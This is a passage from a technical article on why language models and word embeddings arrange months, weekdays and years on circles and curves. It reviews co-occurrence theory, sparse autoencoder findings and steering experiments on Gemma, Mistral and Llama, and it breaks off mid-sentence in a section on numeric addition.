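In modular addition, pairwise counts carry no information about the order of the numbers, so the circle can't come from them. By contrast, word embedding models, of which word2vec (2013) is the best known, learn only from pairwise counts and never have to calculate with months. Training adjusts the word vectors until words that often appear near each other have large dot products.

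Karkada and colleagues built embeddings of this type from English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippling open curve, and the positions of US states along their main directions of variation changed smoothly across the map. They derive all three patterns mathematically from a single property of the counts, and this derivation is the strongest case for the statistical explanation.

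### From counts to vectors

The corpus had 2.72 billion words, drawn from the 25,000 most frequent. For each pair of words, Karkada and colleagues counted how often the two appeared within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. Let $P_{ij}$ be the resulting probability of the pair and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. Unrelated words would have $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

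$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

A pair that occurs twice as often as expected by chance scores 0.67, an unrelated pair scores 0, and a pair that never occurs scores $-2$. For most pairs the score is close to the pointwise mutual information, $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, a standard measure of association.

Training looks for a table $W$, with one row per word, whose dot products match these scores as closely as possible. It minimises $\|WW^\top - M\|^2$, which earlier work by Karkada and others had shown to be a good approximation to word2vec. This problem has an exact solution. The best $d$-dimensional embedding uses the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues (the factors by which $M$ multiplies these patterns), and gives word $i$ the coordinates

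$$\mathbf{w}_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots\right),$$

where $\phi_n(i)$ is the value of the $n$-th pattern at word $i$ and $\lambda_n$ is its eigenvalue. The geometry of the embeddings is therefore fixed once the counts are known.

How strongly two months co-occur depends on the interval between them and hardly at all on where in the year they fall, so January and March co-occur about as strongly as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Because the months form a cycle, each row of the matrix is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. As in the addition table, the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves. How quickly co-occurrence weakens as the interval grows affects only the eigenvalues.

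### A worked example with four seasons

Suppose each season has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons on either side and 0 with the opposite one. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the constant pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ doubles the pattern, so the eigenvalue is 2. The patterns $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, which are a cosine and a sine sampled four times, are unchanged, so their eigenvalue is 1. The alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ gives zero.

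Scaling each pattern to unit length and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives these coordinates:

| Season | Constant | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Summer | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The dot product of spring and summer is 0.5 and that of spring and autumn is 0, as required. All four seasons share the first coordinate, so centring the points, which PCA does automatically, removes it. The seasons then lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.71, a quarter turn apart, even though the only input was a list of pairwise similarities.

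### Circles, ripples and maps

With more than four values, more waves have nonzero eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues found that the similarity of months and of years falls off roughly exponentially, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, where $\Delta x$ is the separation and $\sigma$ sets how far the similarity extends. For a cycle, they add up the contributions from successive turns, since "April" may occur near a mention of the January before it or the January after it. If one full cycle runs from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ and has many evenly spaced values, the centred embedding is

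$$\overline{\mathbf{w}}(x) \propto \left(a_1\cos \pi x,\ a_1\sin \pi x,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \dots\right), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}.$$

The first pair of coordinates traces the circle. The next pair goes around twice per cycle, the one after it three times, and each has a smaller amplitude than the last. These higher harmonics are the ripples. A plot of the top two components shows only the month circle, but adding a third turns it into a loop that rises and falls twice, like the rim of a Pringle.

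The formula also gives the relative sizes of the harmonics. The second has 27% as much variance as the first if the similarity extends over half the cycle ($\sigma = 1$), and 54% if it extends over only a tenth ($\sigma = 0.2$), so the curve bends more when a value resembles only its close neighbours.

Years have no wrap-around. With an exponential fall-off on an open range from $-1$ to $1$, the coordinates alternate between sines and cosines,

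$$\overline{\mathbf{w}}(x) = \left(a_1 s_1(x),\ a_2 c_2(x),\ a_3 s_3(x),\ a_4 c_4(x),\ \dots\right), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},$$

where $s_n$ and $c_n$ are $\sin(k_nx)$ and $\cos(k_nx)$, shifted to average zero and scaled to unit size. The ends of the range change the permitted frequencies. For the sines, they are the positive solutions of $\tan k = -\sigma k$, and for the cosines, those of

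$$\tan k = \frac{k}{1+(\sigma+\sigma^2)\,k^2}.$$

For $\sigma=2$, the lowest two frequencies are 1.84 and 3.19. The slower wave rises from one end of the timeline to the other, and the next one peaks in the middle and dips at both ends. Plotted against each other, these two waves trace an open loop, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

Any two components should trace a Lissajous curve, the looping figure produced when one sine wave sets the horizontal position and another the vertical. The Wikipedia years follow the predicted curves closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years that they slightly break the symmetry. The kinks are some of the best evidence for the statistical explanation, because 1914 and 1939 have no special place on the number line or in the calendar.

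The same waves explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a location. A sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates can approximate the year. For a one-dimensional cycle, the best probe on 21 components leaves at most about 6% of the variance in position unexplained. In two dimensions the error falls more slowly, with the square root of the number of components. US states are unevenly spaced, so no simple formula describes their waves. Karkada and colleagues calculated them numerically, assuming that the similarity of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading patterns vary slowly across the map, as they do in the actual word embeddings.

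### The comparison with language models

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve, and the tables of dot products resembled the predicted ones. They had estimated the theory's parameters from the Wikipedia counts, not from Gemma. The comparison is mostly visual, though, and concerns overall shape. The theory does not reliably predict the absolute size of the waves even in word embeddings. Its simple form assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

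Some of Gemma's geometry has other sources. The model splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors despite being a century apart. For US states, the largest component separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the comparison.

"May" is also a common verb, which pulls its embedding away from the month circle, so Karkada and colleagues excluded it when finding the plane of the circle. In Gemma, "May" is also out of place in every layer when the model is given only that word. When the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer. Gemma's later layers therefore use context to help form a clean circle, which a table of word vectors cannot do. But they could simply be identifying which sense of the word applies, so this is not evidence that any part of the model calculates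 with the circle.

### Removing the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle reflects how often months occur with one another by setting every month–month entry of the matrix to zero, the score for unrelated words. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted scores. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the month–month entries and left the counts for every other pair intact.

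The explanation is that months also share company with other words. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ in which it is most common, so that

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left(1 + g(t - t_i)\right),$$

where $g$ is a bump that averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over $t$ yields

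$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\left(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\right),$$

where $K$ measures how much the two bumps overlap. This depends only on the gap between the two seasons. Translation symmetry, which was an assumption in the earlier derivation, is now a consequence of a shared cause.

The model also explains why deleting a few entries has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, the number of words that vary with the season. The months account for only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is, so zeroing them barely changes the leading waves.

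This robustness depends on compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the block of zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embedding keeps the strong seasonal patterns and drops the weaker ones it would need to reproduce the zeros.

Further tests support the role of seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order disappeared.

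### Correlated features under compression

The autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, which also placed months in a circle, has a decoder, but all the decoder does is rebuild the list of words that went in. It computes its estimate of word $i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j + b_i\right).$$

Here $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference from other words. A negative $b_i$ helps suppress harmful interference, but the autoencoder also relies on some interference. Given "Christmas" alone, it returned about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contained the word, the surrounding words brought the estimate closer to 1. A circular arrangement also prevents false positives. If all twelve months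 are present, their contributions point in every direction and nearly cancel, so they do not cause the autoencoder to mark "Christmas" as present.

In the earlier toy experiment, the circle disappeared once each feature could have its own dimension. The months in the Wikipedia autoencoder also became perpendicular as it grew, although the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement. But in word embeddings, the circle survives even with unlimited dimensions, as long as the month–month counts are intact. This is because an embedding has to reproduce similarities, which perpendicular months would get wrong, while an autoencoder has to reproduce only the words, for which perpendicular directions are ideal. Whether a circle requires a shortage of dimensions therefore depends on the training objective. Next-word prediction doesn't exactly match either of these objectives.

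Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that correlations do not explain every ordered shape. They distinguish presence-coding features, which let a linear classifier detect a word or property, from value-coding features, which let a linear readout recover a quantity such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. Their example is a small network that received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and output the compass direction from one to the other. No pair appeared twice, so the inputs had no correlations for the network to copy. The network still learned a map, and a probe trained on some of the cities located others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 97.9% with the full city vectors, 93.2% with only the directions that encoded the map, and 22.4% with those directions removed.

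Prieto and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of shape by checking whether the arrangement matches how features co-occur in the data. If it does, they attribute the shape to superposition of correlated features. If the inputs are uncorrelated, as in the city task and modular addition, they attribute the shape to the task.

This criterion works when an experimenter controls the pairings, but is much less decisive for ordinary text. Months are correlated in ordinary text, and representing the time of year as a quantity can also help a language model with its task, so a match with co-occurrence doesn't rule out a contribution from the task. Linear decodability doesn't settle the question either, since a probe can recover the year from Wikipedia embeddings that were never trained to use it. Uncorrelated inputs may also have higher-order structure, like the triples in the addition table.

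### When a curve preserves order and distance

A network can keep the months in sequence without keeping them evenly spaced. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives conditions for preserving order and for preserving spacing. It treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year and the number of days separating them. The weaker condition, for order, is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the representation has the same topology as the concept, so a cycle becomes a loop and a timeline becomes a curve with two ends, though either may be stretched or bent.

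Preserving distance takes a further condition, that for nearby values the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance. Modell and colleagues proved that every path $\gamma$ along the manifold then has a length proportional to that of the corresponding path $\eta$ through the concept:

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta).$$

Distance in the concept therefore corresponds to distance along the curve. A straight line through activation space would cut across the bends.

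Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Distances fitted much better when the researchers replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, counting back from the model's release (correlation 0.99). For calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary distance around the year fitted well (0.97). The evidence that distances around the colour wheel were preserved was weaker.

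The logarithmic spacing of the years complicates the account based on symmetry. If similarity depended only on the number of years between two dates, the years would be evenly spaced along the curve. GPT-2's training text may cover recent decades in more detail, which would be a statistical reason for the uneven spacing, but Modell and colleagues did not compare the spacing with word counts.

The two theories also don't match mathematically. The theorem requires a smooth function of squared distance, and an exponential fall-off isn't one because it has a sharp peak at zero distance. In the idealised limit, the full curve of Karkada and colleagues has infinite length and ripples at ever finer scales. It becomes smooth only when the fastest waves are cut off. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues could match distances in the text embeddings only after projecting them onto a few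 dimensions, although they suspect that the other dimensions contain richer aspects of meaning.

Modell and colleagues also offer a functional reason for the bends. A linear readout from a straight line can compute only functions that steadily rise or fall. If the line bends so that a second coordinate is proportional to the square of the position, a linear readout can peak in the middle, and so could respond most to the 1950s. More bends make more functions available to the next layer. Modell and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis and did not test it. Since Karkada and colleagues derive similar bends from counts alone, finding bends does not favour either explanation.

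### Horseshoes and phantom waves

Statisticians knew these shapes long before anyone looked for them in language models. The most familiar is the horseshoe, which the four seasons can reproduce if the similarity between winter and spring is set to zero, so that the seasons form a line instead of a cycle. The two leading components then put spring at $(-0.69, 0.43)$, summer at $(-0.43, -0.43)$, autumn at $(0.43, -0.43)$ and winter at $(0.69, 0.43)$.

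In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) found two horseshoes in the voting records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, one for each party. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that positions points to match a table of dissimilarities. They then proved that legislators spaced evenly along a straight line would produce a horseshoe if their similarity decayed exponentially with distance, with the same waves as in Karkada and colleagues' open case with $\sigma = 2$. The bend therefore does not mean that the two ends of a party have something in common. The order along each horseshoe was real, however, and mostly agreed with an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each member was.

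Similar waves have misled researchers in other fields. According to *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012), genetic similarity between neighbouring populations creates periodic patterns in maps of principal components, which can obscure the traces of actual migrations. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same single pulse at a slightly different time. PCA finds several components, and the extra ones resemble the pulse's rates of change. In physics, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the principal components of systems with translation symmetry to their Fourier transform.

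The month circle is still real, because PCA only rotates the cloud of points and drops some of its dimensions. In word embeddings, the waves are already there because training amounts to finding eigenvectors. But PCA would show the same circle and the same kinds of harmonics if a language model's months were similar in proportion to their closeness because some later layer needed them to be. The resemblance between Gemma's geometry and the theory is therefore weaker evidence for a statistical origin than it first appears. Details that depend on the particular text, such as the kinks at the world wars, are more informative, but Karkada and colleagues report those only for word embeddings.

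### The dot product as a reader

A defender of the functional explanation can object that the training operation reads these vectors, since the model takes the dot product of two word vectors and compares it with their co-occurrence score. The circle lowers the loss because this operation uses the whole of both vectors. That satisfies the origin claim if the claim is taken literally.

The dot product uses the shape only in a weak sense, because the model applies the same operation to every group of words. Months form a circle and years an open curve because their co-occurrence counts differ. The dot product also does not require the circle to be round. Word2vec usually keeps one table of vectors for words and another for the contexts in which they appear. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to compensate leaves every dot product unchanged, so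 an elongated ellipse would fit the counts equally well. Karkada and colleagues obtain a definite shape by assuming that one table starts as a rotated copy of the other.

The objection is stronger for language models, which also end with dot products. A transformer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual-stream vector and that token's output vector. Pressure from this step could produce ordered shapes even if no layer did arithmetic with them. Such shapes would be functional in the same weak sense as those in word embeddings, and the statistics of text would still determine their order.

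More importantly, word embeddings can't show what a larger model does with a shape. In them, co-occurrence is enough to produce a month circle without any calendar arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues cite research showing that language models learn pairwise correlations before more complicated patterns, so a circle could form early and later layers could build on it. They accept that models use such geometry, and treat the origin of a shape and its role in computation as separate research programmes.

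## The circles of weekdays and months in language models

Unlike word embeddings, language models have later layers that could use a circle of weekdays or months. They can also answer questions that depend on calendar order, so researchers can change the circle inside a model and see whether its answer changes. Engels and colleagues did this with circles they had found using software that was not set to look for calendar patterns.

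### Finding the circles with sparse autoencoders

The search relied on how an SAE represents a circle. Two dictionary directions can span the circle's plane, but most points on the circle would then need both at once, and SAE training penalises every active direction. An SAE does better by learning many directions spread around the circle, so that each point needs only a few nearby ones. Neighbouring directions are then almost parallel, so an algorithm that groups directions by angle should put the whole set in one cluster. Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, and the algorithm recovered both.

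Engels and colleagues then sorted about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. They rebuilt the activations from each cluster's directions alone and gave each resulting cloud of points two scores for irreducibility. The scores ignore order, so they also inspected about 500 clusters by eye. Three of these each showed an ordered circle, one of weekdays (ranked 9th of the 1,000), one of months (28th) and one of the years of the twentieth century (15th). Combining the two scores another way dropped the months to 105th. In Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, they inspected some 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and found weekdays and months again, but no other obvious case.

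The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring. That shape fits Olah's account of a linear multidimensional feature, in which scaling the feature changes its intensity.

### Changing the start day inside the model

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day with offsets of one to seven days, and every starting month with offsets of one to twelve months.

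| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so skill at that task can't have produced its circles, although some other use might have. Of Mistral's 37 errors, 30 were one day or month too early. Reading the circle imprecisely would produce near misses like these, but so would miscounting.

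The main experiment changed the activation at the start-day token. Engels and colleagues numbered the days from 0 to 6 and fitted a linear probe $\mathbf{P}$ that maps the activation to a point on a unit circle, $\mathbf{c}(\alpha) = (\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}, \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7})$ for day $\alpha$. To make the model treat the start day as $\alpha'$, they replaced the activation with

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{P}^{+}\left(\mathbf{c}(\alpha') - \mathbf{P}\bar{\mathbf{x}}\right),$$

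where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over all prompts and $\mathbf{P}^{+}$ converts a change in circle coordinates back into a change in activation. The result is the same average activation every time, apart from its position in one plane. That position comes from the formula for a circle and not from a run in which the model read the new day.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this patch shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt naming the new day. The evidence was stronger for weekdays than for months. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the start day to the last token. The patch also usually beat a baseline that swapped the five leading principal components. But that baseline kept the rest of the original activation, which could still have encoded the old day, so the comparison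 doesn't show that the circle contains anything the five components lack.

Engels and colleagues also tested the plane from their SAE search, which they had found without reference to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, patching in this plane put the model's score for the new answer 2.01 above its score for the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe fitted to the task prompts. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE probe still gave a lead of 2.32, while the prompt-fitted probe gave almost none. This makes it less likely that the circle's effect is a by-product of fitting a probe to a few dozen prompts.

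Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral 7B's state to points throughout the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. The angle largely determined the model's most likely answer. They concluded that the model encodes the day as an angle and that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

The experiments show that later layers can extract the start day from a position in this plane, but not that those layers use the calendar order of the positions. If a later layer only detected seven separate directions, each patch would work just as well, and the plane would still divide into seven slices by angle. Such a layer could tell the days apart equally well if they were arranged around the circle in any other order.

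### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined the paths between days as well as the days themselves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the answer. They averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points for weekdays and twelve for months. In a space of 64 principal components, they joined each set of points with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through every point. These points represent answers, whereas Engels and colleagues had patched start days.

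A second curve describes the model's behaviour. For each question, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the probability of every day as the next token, plus one figure for all other tokens. They averaged these distributions by correct answer and joined them with a curve of the same kind, measuring the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt p - \sqrt q\rVert,$$

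which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the model gives the right day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. The distance is then 0.66 between the distributions for Friday and Saturday, 0.95 between Friday and Sunday, and 1 between Friday and Monday. The behaviour curve is a loop because the model's small doubts favour neighbouring days.

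Wurgaft and colleagues found that distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the behaviour curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the same activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 and 0.53. The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because any two loops that pass through the same seven days in the same order, at fairly even spacing, will have nearly proportional distances. Most of the points in the weekday comparison were also interpolated along the fitted curves. The weaker straight-line correlations may be more informative. On a flat, evenly spaced circle, straight-line distances would correlate with distances around the rim at about 0.98, so these activation loops probably bend through further dimensions.

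In the causal test, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. Along a curved path, probability shifted through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call "teleportation", and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. The outputs' total deviation from the behaviour curve was 0.34 on the curved path and 0.93 on the straight path for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months.

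Part of this contrast follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues built the curve. It passes through the average activation for every day, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday has to go through Tuesday and Wednesday. The two methods also differed in how much of the prompt's activation they changed. Straight-line steering replaced all of it, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 leading components.

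The jumps suggest that the model uses more than an angle in a plane. On a flat circle with Monday at 0 degrees, Thursday is at 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is at 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but at only 22% of the radius. A layer that used the angle would therefore favour Tuesday and Wednesday in the middle of the path. A direct jump from Monday to Thursday would be expected if each day also had its own direction outside the plane.

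Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path on the behaviour curve. Starting from the straight line, an optimiser then searched for activations that produced the outputs along that path. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. The optimiser's goal did not refer to the activation curve, so this is better evidence than the forward test that the curve matters. But the target outputs still included the days in between, which pulled the path towards activations for those days.

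### How an answer is held and how it is computed

All these activations came from layer 28 of 32. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the geometry, and they acknowledge that their experiments manipulate outputs directly rather than the intermediate steps of a computation. Their result therefore seems to concern how Llama represents an answer it has already computed, and may reveal little about how it computes that answer.

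Later measurements support this inference. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, steered the same model on the same kind of question, both at the start-day token and at the answer position. Changing the start day produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but by layer 22 it never did. Steering at the answer position never worked until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. So by layer 28, changing the start day no longer affects the answer, which is largely determined by the state at the answer position. The final dot products with the output vectors may be enough to create a loop at this stage, because the output probabilities also form a loop.

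### Midnight on Tuesday

Neither set of experiments establishes whether points on the circle between the days represent anything. In the July 2024 notes from Anthropic, Olah proposed continuity as one way to tell a multidimensional feature from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. Finding that a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

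Continuity also affects whether a representation counts as irreducible. Seven isolated points in a plane would fail the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains a separate, lower-dimensional part of the set. The graded scores allow gaps. In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with almost nothing along the sides, and they noted that filling these gaps would improve the weekday circle's score.

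They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane of the weekdays. The early versions shifted towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Their SAE clusters for Mistral also included a "weekend" group between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. The position of "winter" is weak evidence of continuity, though, because a word that often occurs near both December and January would also end up between them in a word embedding.

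### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues tested continuity directly in Llama 3.1 8B, with some checks in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a spline through the seven weekday averages, but they mostly used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They chose these because questions that demand a weekday as the answer might force the model into seven distinct states. They changed the activation at the weekday token in layer 2 and measured the effect at the final full stop, mainly in layer 28.

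Gupta and colleagues based their first test on earlier findings that activations from real inputs tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. When they moved the state around the ring at constant speed, the later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This contrast sharpened from layer to layer. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed much more smoothly, which may explain the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues had seen.

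They also calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one, at points across the whole disc. Sensitivity was lowest in seven bands running outwards from the centre, one through each day, which are the spokes of the title. The table shows how many times greater the sensitivity was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
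|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The pattern is strong only for movement around the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it hardly exists for other movement. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the plateaus is unclear, and that the high sensitivity between days might depend on how the spline fills the gaps. A simpler reason to expect gaps at layer 2 is that a weekday token can be only one of seven words and two layers allow little adjustment for context, so perhaps no input ever puts the model in a state between two days.

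Their tests of what might fill the gaps are stronger. One test used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times. Clock time varied almost entirely along a direction at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, late times moved a day towards the next one, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

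Gupta and colleagues then tested whether these small shifts affect the time of day the model predicts. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the predicted hour. If the ring represented continuous time, moving halfway to the next day should change the prediction by about twelve hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents time of day in a form that affects its predictions, but not as a position between two weekdays.

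The space between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the pair of days and the balance between them. As the balance became more even, activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke, the line from the centre to that day. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, but they got no further from the nearest spoke. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke. Averaging the activations from both spokes would have given a point between the days, where few individual activations lie.

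Five other ways of phrasing the uncertainty gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For adjacent days, the spokes were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly, so the test is least informative for pairs such as Monday and Tuesday, where a continuous ring would be most plausible. The inward movement again fits Olah's account of intensity, even though the evidence goes against his example of continuity. Wurgaft and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Asking about larger numbers of days made the model less certain, and the answers formed separate rings stacked into a curved cylinder.

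In their last test, Gupta and colleagues looked for intermediate states in ordinary web text. They analysed 32,799 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. Before any correction, the points seemed to fill the gaps between days, with a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii when adjacent days are 0.90 apart. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that affects all the days equally, but not a rotation, which moves days on opposite sides of the ring in opposite directions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the points formed seven separate clusters, so context had shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

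Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekdays are better described as seven discrete states arranged in a circle than as a continuous ring. They do not consider the circle spurious, and they note that weekdays may be especially prone to this result because there are only seven of them.

### Reading the day and using the order

The claim that language models use these circles holds for weekdays in a limited form. Later layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B get the start day from a plane in which the days form a circle, and changing the day's position in that plane changes the answer. The same is true of months, though the evidence is weaker. These layers may still treat each position as a separate label, without using which days or months are next to it.

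A language model could use the order of the weekdays in a computation even though there are gaps between them on the circle. The small networks that add modulo 113 also have only a fixed set of positions on each circle, and they still compute with the angles. "Two days later" could be a rotation that moves each of the seven points to another. Engels and colleagues suspected something like this because they found a clear circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral 7B after subtracting what the start day and the offset could each explain separately. But Feucht and colleagues could not find such a circle in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where that model computes the sum.

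It is not yet known whether the month circle is continuous. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays. The month circle might well be continuous, since text refers to points within a month much more often than to points between two days, and Modell and colleagues found evenly spaced calendar dates in a text-embedding model. A direct test would be to move a language model's state halfway from March to April and check whether the model then predicts a date in the middle of the month.

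## How language models add numbers and months

A language model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six places around its circle of months. It could also treat August as the number 8, add 6, and convert the result back to a month. Language models place numbers on circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic rather than the calendar. The periods a model uses when answering the question are therefore a clue to which method it is using.

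### Numbers on several circles at once

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied a Fourier transform to the number vectors of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL and found strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 4, 14 and 24. The sine and cosine of such a wave form a Fourier feature, which places each number on a circle.

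Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, added a straight line to the circles. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix applied to the list

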